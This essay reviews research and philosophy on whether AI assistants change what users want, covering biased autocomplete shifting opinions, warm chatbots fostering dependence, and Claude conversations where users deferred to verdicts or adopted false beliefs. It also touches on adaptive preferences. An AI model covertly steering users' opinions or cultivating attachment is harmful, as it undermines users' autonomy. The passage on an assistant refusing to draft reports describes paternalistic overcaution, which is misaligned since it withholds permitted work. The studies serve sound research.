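When Daniel started listening to jazz, he couldn't yet appreciate what made it worth the effort. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration, which means working to acquire a value that one only partly grasps. Aspirants act on proleptic reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Part of such a reason makes sense to the person now, as Daniel's trust in his friend's taste does. The rest becomes clear only once they have acquired the value. Aspiration is more gradual than a leap into parenthood, so the aspirant can learn and adjust. Aspirants often need help, such as a teacher to choose records for Daniel, but they have to do the work of acquiring the value themselves.

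An assistant that helps users become who they want to be must decide how closely to hold them to their aspirations when these change too. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. It resembles the choice between static and dynamic alignment. A personalised adviser can keep to its user's original values (drop anchor) or follow their current values and aspirations (chase the horizon). Lang imagines an adviser that models both its user's present self and the self they want to become, and gives advice to narrow the gap. A lapsed vegetarian staying with a generous host asks it whether to eat a meat dish. The adviser mentions the user's vegetarian ideal, and the user replies that they don't identify with it.

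The adviser's models may have been wrong from the start, the user may have changed, or the user may still hold the ideal and be disowning it to excuse a lapse. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia. On Callard's account, someone in this state has two opposed ways of valuing and acts on the one they don't endorse. Lang thinks the adviser should side by default with the values the user endorses on reflection, but not always, because the opposing view may be the beginning of a better one. Huckleberry Finn, for example, believes he is doing wrong when he helps Jim escape from slavery.

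Lang proposes that the adviser and user reason together, which he calls co-reasoning. The adviser asks what has changed, what the user felt when it gave its advice, and whether they have ever risen to a commitment that seemed too demanding. Both sides must give reasons. The adviser demands better ones when a change is sudden, important and poorly explained, and it leaves its models unchanged if the answer remains unclear. It can decline to accept that the user has changed, but it doesn't veto or coerce. If Alice cancelled her instruction on a bad day, the adviser would question her more closely than if she had been reconsidering for months.

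Lang's case for this is philosophical rather than experimental. The method suits people who can explain themselves, and he leaves open how to design advisers for those with little self-insight. A more serious problem is that an adviser can alter the signs it looks for. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed oneself points to akrasia, while feeling distant from an old value points to a real change. The soothed Alice feels distant from her old worries and doesn't feel she has betrayed herself, but only because of what the assistant did.

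Like Villiger, Lang warns that an adviser's claims about its user can be self-fulfilling. He recommends that advisers exert little influence by default. He also points out that advertisers, campaigns and friends already influence people, often without their consent, so the danger is not new. But a trusted adviser that knows its user well could be harder to resist than an advertisement.

### Whether contested values return

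A critic could object that people disagree about how preferences should change. A community that prizes obedience or tradition may care less about self-determination. Religious parents who raise a child in their faith shape values that the child can't yet redirect. Some people consider this a normal upbringing, while others consider it indoctrination.

One reply is that the dispute is at least narrower, since people who disagree about religion or diet can still agree that nobody should use drugs or deception to win converts. The argument in *The Value Change Problem* requires only that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and it leaves open where the line falls. This defence is reasonable, but developers are troubled by less clear cases, such as an assistant that soothes Alice without force, using only true statements.

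Kanwal and Tran admit that their constraints reflect normative choices and are not uniquely correct. They want developers to state such choices rather than leave them hidden in a system's design. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate if a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and that protecting the person's agency may then require intervening. But somebody would have to decide which existing preferences are harmful, which is the decision that judging only the process was supposed to avoid.

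Lang claims only a qualified neutrality. His adviser can adapt to many moral outlooks, but its theory of how values change has to stay fixed. If users could revise that theory, the adviser would have to use the old theory to approve the new one, and would lose its grounds for the approval once it made the switch. Lang also denies that people can coherently use personalisation to submit to an assistant that disregards their perspective, and compares this to Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery. For a user with repugnant aims, such as a committed eugenicist, he considers accepting the risk, filtering out extreme values, or relying on scrutiny to weaken them, though scrutiny might instead teach the eugenicist better arguments.

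Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people who disagree negotiate, and expect them to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes. When an assistant has little effect on anyone but its user, they think people need not agree, since each can use an assistant that serves their own goals. Alice could then choose a strict assistant in January and replace it with a lenient one in June, so this freedom doesn't settle which of her choices should stand.

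Edelman and colleagues reply that a standard can restrict the form of values without determining their content, as grammar does for sentences. They describe an earlier study that asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed the participants about what they would attend to when choosing a response. Some who began by citing the Bible came to focus on giving the girl chances to consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether following one of these values instead of another would make a person wiser. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% called both the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win. People with opposed views can evidently accept a common procedure, at least within one country. Their acceptance is weaker evidence that the procedure finds wiser values, because the model that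 interviewed them may have influenced what they said.

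## Does using AI change what people want?

The language model that interviewed people about abortion may have changed their values, or it may only have helped them put existing values into words. The same doubt applies to everyday use of AI. Alice's case matters more if assistants often change what people want. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether they do.

### What a study would have to show

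A convincing study has to find a change in what people want, not only in what they believe. This is hard because most survey answers depend on both. Suppose a woman who used to take her problems to friends now says she would rather talk to a chatbot. She may have found it a better listener than she expected, in which case she still wants a good listener and has only changed her mind about where to find one. Or she may no longer care whether the listener knows her, which would be a change in a fundamental preference. Researchers can partly separate the two by also asking about her beliefs before and after she starts using the chatbot. A stricter test would correct any false beliefs and then ask again what she prefers, since a preference that disappears when a false belief is corrected depended on that belief.

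The study also needs a comparison group. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people's goals shift over months anyway, as they grow older and their circumstances change. People who choose to use AI heavily may also differ from people who don't, so researchers should ideally randomize who uses it and how.

Finally, the change has to last. Simon and colleagues found that preferences formed during a decision could fade within 15 minutes, so a survey taken right after a conversation may record a preference that is gone a few hours later.

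Few studies can meet all three standards. Mitchell and colleagues explain that randomised trials can isolate causes, but usually last only weeks, lose many participants, and involve people who know they are being recorded. Records of real use cover far more people behaving naturally, but other events may explain any change the records show. Simulated users put nobody at risk, but tend to behave less realistically as the simulation gets longer.

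### How much answers change without AI

People's answers can be unsteady even when no AI is trying to influence them. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, people changed their answers to repeated pairs of patients 6 to 20% of the time. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the position of the patients so that nobody would recognise a repeated pair. People who took longer to decide or weighed more facts were somewhat less consistent.

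Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although this relationship was weak. Even the 147 people whose answers and models were both fairly steady came to rely more on whichever fact they considered most important. They may have been tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered to them.

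Random changes in people's answers can look like a trend. Suppose a quarter of people in a survey choose AI over a human, and a tenth of each group later switch for no particular reason. Then 2.5% of the whole sample switch away from AI and 7.5% switch to it, so AI's share rises from 25% to 30% although nothing has made people favor it more. In practice, the two groups may switch at different rates, and people may answer more consistently about their own lives than about hypothetical kidney patients. But researchers who only asked AI users the same question twice could mistake such switching for an effect of AI.

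### Five minutes with a human or an AI listener

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether a short conversation affects whom people want to talk to next. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, and told them which they would get. They talked by text for five minutes. The AI listener was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive as the AI.

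Afterwards, participants said whether they would prefer an AI or a human stranger the next time they had such an experience. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared both in people who had initially wanted an AI and in those who had wanted a person.

The comparison looks different with their original choices included. Shi and colleagues' counts of participants imply the following:

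| | Chose AI before the conversation | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to an AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Talked to a person | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap arose because people who talked to a person became more willing to do so again. The share choosing AI barely rose among those who had talked to an AI. The experiments had no group that skipped the conversation, so they can't show what either share would have been without one. They support the claim that people tend to return to the kind of listener they have just tried, but they provide little evidence that five minutes with an AI makes people more willing to choose AI overall.

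Changed beliefs could explain much of the result. People who first chose the AI expected a human listener to be more judgemental, by 1.93 points on a seven-point scale. After talking to a person, participants rated human listeners 1.23 points higher for being non-judgemental than before. After talking to an AI, they rated it 1.07 points higher for emotional support. Among those who had wanted a person, this rating rose to about where it had started among people who preferred AI. Participants may all have wanted a supportive, non-judgemental listener throughout, and learned more about where to find one. This would resemble the traveller's switch from the train to the bus.

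People who had chosen to talk to an AI and got one rated the conversation as more empathic and enjoyable than any other group did. But when Shi and colleagues used a language model to score the AI's replies for empathy, replies to people who had chosen an AI scored no higher than replies to people who had not. A high rating may therefore partly reflect an existing preference rather than anything the AI did.

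The experiments could not show whether changes in preference last, because participants chose their next listener immediately. Shi and colleagues also note that some people who had not received the listener they wanted may have answered strategically, hoping to get the opposite of what they asked for.

### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

To look for longer-lasting effects, Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day, and analysed 981 who did. They randomly assigned some to personal topics and others to impersonal ones, and let a third group talk about anything. Before and after the month, participants said whom they would talk to about personal issues, and could choose both a chatbot and a person.

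| Topic of conversation | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for participants' original preferences, Shi and colleagues found that the odds of choosing AI were about three times as high in the personal group as in the impersonal group (95% confidence interval 2.09 to 4.38), and 2.25 times as high in the group free to discuss anything (1.55 to 3.25). The odds of choosing a person were 44% lower in the personal group than in the impersonal group. They were also lower in the group free to discuss anything, but not by enough to rule out chance.

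Shi and colleagues describe this shift as occurring only when conversations turned personal. But the unrestricted group moved almost as far towards AI as the personal group, although a language model classified only 9.6% of its conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. If emotional talk were the main cause, the unrestricted group would probably have moved much less.

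Across all participants, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, about as much as random switching could produce in the example above. The comparison between topics makes it unlikely that random switching or the passing of a month explains the whole shift, because the impersonal group hardly changed. But every group used ChatGPT daily, so the trial compares ways of using AI and can't show what would have happened in a month without it.

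Dropout weakens the comparison. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, largely because others missed surveys or daily tasks. People who disliked discussing their problems with a chatbot may have been especially likely to leave the personal group. The groups also differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the impersonal group chose AI. If the groups were about the same size, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred trials. Adjusting for the original preference helps, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

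The odds that a participant later chose AI roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in how often ChatGPT validated their feelings. Expressions of empathy and affection had similar associations. However, people who were already warming to the chatbot may have confided in it more and so received more validation, which would make the validation partly a result of their shift toward AI.

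The month-long study is better evidence of a changed preference than the five-minute experiments, because participants gave their final answers after a month of use rather than one conversation. It still doesn't distinguish a change in wants from a change in beliefs, because Shi and colleagues compared beliefs about listeners before and after only in the shorter experiments. They also didn't ask participants again after the daily conversations stopped, or check whom participants turned to in real life.

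### Liking an AI less while seeking it more

Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes pursue things they enjoy less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in a trial with 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

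The researchers made five versions of one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, using a steering vector, a pattern that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Adding it made the chatbot warmer, more personal and more inclined to seek a relationship. Subtracting it made the chatbot colder and more formal. They assigned participants to the versions at random, and also decided at random whether they would discuss emotional topics or British politics. The warm versions compared with the cold ones as follows:

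| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the chatbot | +7.4 |
| How likeable they found it | +5.4 |
| How helpful they found it | +0.2, no clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew fonder of the cold ones. Over the month, people also felt less understood by the chatbot and sadder at the end of conversations, and both changes were faster with warmer versions.

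Changed beliefs explain this pattern less easily than they explain Shi and colleagues' results. If people sought more AI companionship only because they had discovered how good it was, their sense of being understood should not have been falling. But the warm versions were still more engaging than the cold ones at the end, so participants who had used them may have planned to seek more companionship because they had enjoyed it more. The evidence that wanting separated from liking comes mainly from their opposite trends over time. Most of the rise in sadness, though, came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and being sad that something is ending isn't quite the same as wanting more of it.

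Kirk and colleagues also tracked how each participant's liking and wanting changed over time. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without becoming more attached. The remaining 23.0% became more attached while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependence. They estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, an increase of about four percentage points. Combining warmth with emotional topics raised the figure to one in 11. Wanting was again measured by sadness at the end of conversations, so these results are signs of attachment rather than diagnoses.

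Most of these measures are self-reports, so Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Moderately warm versions received the most goodbyes, but the warm versions as a group did not receive significantly more than the cold ones. Some people who said goodbye may just have been polite.

In a separate trial, 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and returned a month later. By then, those who had talked to a warm version and those who had talked to a cold one differed by only 1.3 points in how inclined they were to seek AI companionship, which could easily be chance. This suggests that one conversation has no lasting effect on this preference. People in the month-long trial ended up with stronger intentions to seek AI companionship than people who had talked to the chatbot only once.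 But Kirk and colleagues had not assigned people to the two trials at random, so differences between the participants could be responsible. They also did not follow the month-long group after its conversations had stopped.

The change brought people no clear benefit. After a month, users of the warm and cold versions did equally well on combined measures of emotional and social health. People who had discussed emotional topics had very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

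The effects may matter for ordinary chatbots because they peaked at a moderate level of warmth, 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the unmodified model and 1 is the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models and placed the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28. Their results also suggest that ratings from single conversations, which developers often use in training, overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month.

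### Opinions that change while people write and judge

People's goals can also change within a single task. In a 2024 study by Shankar and colleagues, some people grading a language model's outputs revised their criteria to fit what the model tended to produce. This doesn't show that AI was responsible, because some of Keswani and colleagues' participants also simplified their criteria as they judged more patients, without seeing any AI outputs.

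Experiments with writing assistants come closer to isolating the effect of AI because researchers can control what the assistant suggests. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people whether social media is good for society. Some wrote their answers with an assistant that favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people writing without AI to produce a paragraph supporting that side, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with it.

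Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes one in which people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some received suggestions in favour of it, about 24 words at a time, which they could accept by pressing a key. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without it. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted.

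The researchers also gave a separate group the assistant's arguments as a list before they began writing. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so new information probably doesn't explain the whole shift. Receiving the arguments while writing one's own answer seems to make them more persuasive.

In the other experiment, participants gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who received biased suggestions moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's opinions did not change. Most people who had seen the suggestions thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

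This is strong evidence that AI can change attitudes, since the experiments randomly assigned participants and included a group without AI. It is weaker evidence that AI can change what people want. Someone may come to oppose fracking because they now think it pollutes water, or because they now care more about clean water than cheap energy, and their answer on a five-point scale could be the same in both cases. The researchers also measured only short-term effects, and they don't know what caused the shift. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it. Or the assistant's arguments may have been fresh in their minds, in which case the effect might fade as quickly as other preferences formed during a task.

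The researchers warned some people before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the AI was biased, but their attitudes still shifted, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that in medical decision tasks, stressing an AI system's risk of error, rather than its accuracy, made people less likely to follow its mistakes and pick up its biases. In an experiment on political misconceptions, people were also harder to persuade when they thought the model was politically biased (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2026).

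These results don't necessarily conflict. A person warned about a wrong medical recommendation can recheck the case for errors, and someone who distrusts a chatbot in a debate can discount its claims. There is less to check when the suggestion is an opinion and the user has already worked it into their essay. But the experiments differed in many ways, so this explanation needs testing. A developer can't assume that a label such as "this assistant may be biased" will protect users' opinions.

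### Signs of influence in conversations with Claude

In randomised trials, researchers ask people to use AI in a particular way. To study ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three forms of what they call situational disempowerment, in which a user might form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values.

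The framework's example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. First, an assistant might falsely convince them that the forest is only scrubland. Second, they might know the facts but come under subtle pressure to put economic needs first, although that isn't what they care about most. Third, they might ask the assistant to write a public comment, and the result might not express their view. Only the second case comes close to a change in what the person wants. Even there, the framework compares the person's judgement with values they already have, so it is less clear how it would treat someone whose values had changed.

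Claude models classified the conversations and summarised them so that researchers would not have to read users' messages. They rated each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check, their ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time. With only four levels, this is a lenient test, because a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

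Severe risk was rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind daily. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

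Conversations that put users' value judgements at risk were often about relationships. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a firm verdict instead of helping them work out what they valued. Users usually asked for these verdicts and seldom argued with them. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself. A patient may rely on a doctor's judgement without being worse off, even though the doctor could abuse that trust.

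A conversation that could change what a user wants doesn't necessarily do so. A user who asks Claude whether to leave a partner may already have decided to leave, may ignore the answer, or may follow it and remain glad years later. The researchers had no record of what users wanted beforehand, no comparison group, and no way to link a person's separate conversations. The same limits apply to their finding, from a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, that risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The models may have changed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in them, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

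Among the rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe risk. Training directly on such ratings could therefore favour risky behaviour, as it did with Williams and colleagues' simulated users. Sharma and colleagues found less of a problem with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, selecting the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

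Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a message drafted by Claude to a partner, a relative or someone they were attracted to, and then regretted it. One typical complaint was "it wasn't me". They found no confirmed distortion of value judgements in this sample, but they could detect it only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

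Regret is good evidence that someone acted against their values, but it also suggests that those values survived. The people who regretted sending Claude's messages could see the mismatch because they still cared about speaking for themselves. If the conversations had changed what they cared about, they might have been pleased with the messages and reported no regret. Similarly, users gave above-average approval ratings to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs, and most of those users never expressed regret.

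## Does satisfaction count when people have adapted to fewer options?

Users may express no regret because they have nothing to regret, or because they have stopped wanting what they lost. In the second case, they have adaptive preferences, which people form because their options are limited. Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1980s about how much it matters to satisfy such preferences, mostly with poverty and discrimination in mind.

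### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high vine, can't reach them and declares them too green. Elster uses the fox to argue against utilitarianism in the title chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983). If only the satisfaction of wants matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

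In a preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton points out that the fable doesn't quite fit. The fox is mistaken about the grapes, and learning the truth might bring back his appetite. A fox who knew the grapes were sweet but no longer wanted them would not be mistaken. Holton also summarises two of Elster's objections to the rule of satisfying whatever wants people have. First, if people can adapt to anything, the rule gives no guidance, because they will end up satisfied whatever anyone does. Second, the fox would still have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

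People can also set out to want less. A Stoic or Buddhist may train themselves to have only desires that fit the world. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it in the same way, because the planner directs the change, while the change in the fox happens "behind his back". Planning usually raises a person's opinion of what they can have, while adaptation usually lowers their opinion of what they can't, often by more than necessary. For example, a runner with a ruined knee might learn to love swimming through planning, or might come to believe through adaptation that running was never worthwhile.

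Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the two processes differ but thinks Elster never explains why. The problem with the fox's change can't be that it is unconscious, since most preferences form unconsciously, including the wish to eat or sleep. The fact that planners follow their meta-preferences doesn't explain the difference either. Colburn borrows Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but was brought up to wish she were more obedient. That wish may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

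Colburn argues that adaptation works only while the person is unaware of it. The fox can't think "I find these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour for that reason. Once he knows, he must either find another reason to dislike them or give up his opinion. Colburn calls such influence covert, and argues that it undermines autonomy because the person isn't really deciding what is valuable. Character planners know why their preferences are changing, so the influence on them isn't covert.

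### Why Sen and Nussbaum distrust satisfaction

The economist Amartya Sen objects less to how people become content than to treating their contentment as the only measure of how well they live. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with life. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable but denies that it is the only thing of value. He argues that a life full of deprivation can't amount to a high standard of living just because the person has stopped minding. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* treats this as a separate criticism from Elster's, and adds that few writers dismiss adaptive preferences altogether.

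Sen also distinguishes two uses of satisfaction that economists often confuse. They can treat it as the thing that matters, and ask how much of it a person has. Or they can use it to rank other things, and ask which the person would rather have. In his example, someone ranks all goods the same way in two periods but gets less satisfaction from each of them in the second, so they can own better goods and be less satisfied. Adaptation can do the reverse. Suppose a tenant moves from a warm flat to a damp one and gradually learns to expect less:

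| | Satisfaction with the warm flat | Satisfaction with the damp flat |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 6 | 3 |
| A year later | 9 | 7 |

The tenant's satisfaction has risen from 6 to 7, although they preferred the warm flat at both times. A landlord would record an improvement if they asked how satisfied the tenant was, but a loss if they asked the tenant to compare the flats. Sen finds nothing puzzling about someone still valuing a thing they have learned to be happy without. The fox is a harder case because he no longer prefers the grapes to going without, so asking him to compare the two wouldn't reveal a loss.

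Sen therefore doesn't think desires are an adequate measure either. People usually desire things because they value them, so it would be strange to explain why something is valuable by saying that they desire it. His alternative, the capability approach, is to look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat well or get an education.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She lists central capabilities that she thinks everyone should have, and notes that many people have preferred not to grant women some of them. She describes a group of women who began to protest about their lack of clean water and electricity only after a consciousness-raising programme. The programme would count as a failure if judged by the women's satisfaction, because their discontent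 rose sharply, but Nussbaum regards this change as progress.

A defender of preferences can reply that the women may always have preferred clean water but hadn't known they could demand it. If so, the programme gave them information rather than new preferences, and we can see that it helped them without using a list of capabilities. This reply is plausible for clean water, but less so for people who know what they are missing and have stopped wanting it.

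The evidence on how often people adapt to fewer options is mixed. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to do so. David Clark reviewed research on developing countries and found only limited support for the claim that poor people adapt. Robeyns concludes that adaptation is real, but that researchers can easily see it where it doesn't exist.

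### Khader's account of flourishing

The philosopher Serene Khader thinks that Elster's definition misses many of the cases that worry people. As Robeyns reports, Khader calls a preference adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
- The person formed it in conditions that were bad for their basic flourishing.
- The person would probably not have formed it in better conditions.

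A woman who eats last and least because she thinks her husband deserves the food could meet all three conditions, even if she has never wanted more and so her preference isn't a case of sour grapes. The fox would meet them only if he needed the grapes. Khader keeps the idea of flourishing vague and limits it to basics, which people from different cultures are more likely to agree on.

Khader also says that an aid worker who suspects a group has adaptive preferences should first talk with its members about how those preferences affect their lives. If the suspicion seems right, the worker and the members should look together for a way to change things. She warns of three mistakes outsiders make. They may mistake a lack of options for a psychological problem, misunderstand a trade-off between different goods, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. For example, the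 woman who eats little may want more food but be unable to afford it, or she may be saving for her daughter's school fees.

Robeyns points out that participation has a weakness too, since a group brought up to expect little may leave valuable things off its list because it thinks them unattainable. Khader's standard of flourishing is meant to prevent such omissions, and the conversation helps keep outsiders from applying that standard badly.

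### In defence of adapting

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Preferences ordinarily give people some reason to act, and it isn't obvious why a preference that formed because an option was closed should be different. The runner who now loves swimming has good reason to swim, and wouldn't be more rational if they spent their life longing to run. Bruckner separates worthy adaptive preferences from unworthy ones by whether the person would endorse them on reflection, so a preference that passes this test can carry full weight.

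Bruckner admits that his appeal to reflective endorsement needs more work. People can reflectively endorse irrational things, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but requiring them to know everything relevant before their endorsement counts would be too demanding. A critic could also say that somebody who sets their aims very low to avoid frustration is wasting their talents, even if they endorse doing so. Bruckner rejects this objection because he doesn't think a person's potential determines which of their desires are worthwhile.

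In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for a person, depending on when they assess it. Her argument relies on the possibility of transformative experiences. Suppose a girl in a village without a secondary school gives up on studying and comes to love farming. At forty, she may gain far more from better land than from a place at university. Yet at twelve, she might have had better prospects if the village had had a secondary school. Her love of farming is now a good guide to what would benefit her, but it doesn't show that the lack of a school did her no harm.

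### A user who wanted to write well

Maya wants to write well. She lets an assistant draft a few reports when she is busy, then all of them, and then her letters too. After a year, she no longer cares about writing and wants only finished text. She gives the assistant five stars. Suppose that she lost interest because her employer had doubled her workload and left her no time to practise, and that she now says writing was always a waste of effort. The accounts treat her satisfaction differently:

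| Account | Does her satisfaction count? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Not as proof that she has lost nothing | Whether she could still have practised, and whether she chose to give up the ambition |
| Sen and Nussbaum | As one good among several | What she can still do without the assistant |
| Khader | Yes, unless her basic flourishing suffers | How much she needs to write for herself, and what she says about it |
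| Bruckner | Yes, if she would endorse her new preference on reflection | How she appraises it |
| Terlazzo | Yes, for Maya as she is now | What she could have become instead |

If Maya had always had time and a good teacher, Elster would not object, because writing would have been within her reach and her loss of interest would be an ordinary change of taste. He would also object less if she had decided that she couldn't both keep her job and learn to write, and had taught herself to enjoy editing drafts. On Colburn's version, someone could test her preference by telling her its likely cause. If she then says she would still rather spend her evenings with her children, she has a reason of her own. If she says she misses writing, the satisfaction behind her five-star rating depended on her not knowing why she had changed.

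Sen's approach gives the least weight to how Maya feels. A person who can no longer write a condolence letter or argue against a dismissal without help has lost something, even if she never notices. But many people live well without writing well, so Khader would probably not call Maya's preference adaptive. Khader's answer would change if Maya couldn't defend her interests in writing without an assistant that her employer could take away.

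Bruckner's account seems to fit Maya best as long as her reflection is independent of the assistant. If she works out her view of writing by talking to the assistant that writes for her, the conversation may produce her endorsement. Terlazzo's account has a different difficulty, because saying that the earlier Maya would have done better to become a writer requires comparing two possible later Mayas, one who loves writing and one who loves finished text. That comparison needs either a common scale for their preferences, with the problems Pettigrew faced, or a view of what is good for her that doesn't rest on preferences.

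It also helps to know whether Maya could go back to writing. Suppose her workload returns to normal and her employer offers a writing course. If she takes it eagerly, the old ambition was probably still there. If she declines, her tastes may have changed for good, or a year without practice may have made writing so hard that the option is still partly closed to her.

### The charge of paternalism

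Discounting a contented person's satisfaction can seem like telling them they don't know what is good for them. This is a serious objection when academics do it to the poor people they study in other countries, and perhaps more serious when a technology company does it to users it has never met. For example, an assistant that refused to draft Maya's reports until she had tried to write them herself would be treating an adult like a schoolchild.

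But developers can choose not to count Maya's contentment as success without overriding anything she asks for. Sen's argument is about how to measure a person's standard of living, and it doesn't imply that a better one should be forced on anyone. The assistant could keep writing the reports while its developers looked for other evidence that it was helping.

In another reply, *Disability, rationality, and justice* distinguishes adaptive preferences that are a poor guide to a person's well-being from those that are a poor guide to justice, and holds that only the first kind are irrational. A wheelchair user may sensibly lose interest in travelling by train because the local station has no lift, but that doesn't excuse the railway. Similarly, even if Maya has adapted wisely to her workload, the workload may still be unfair.

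These replies justify less when someone tries to change the preference. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions openly try to change preferences, as health services do when they treat addiction, and that bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. They also cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes what people want from work, care and risk. But Maya is neither ill nor coerced, and a busy job is a much weaker reason to intervene than addiction.

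Standard accounts hold that adaptive preferences are always bad for people, which implies that removing them always helps. The talk abstract in Virginia Tech's *Rosa Terlazzo Speaks on Adaptive Preference Interventions* (2019) points out that removing them could do harm if some become good for people over time. The case for helping Maya to practise is therefore strongest in the first weeks, while she still wants to write. A year later, the assistant might offer to teach her, but pressing the offer would mean trying to make her want something else.

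### Assistants that measure success by satisfaction

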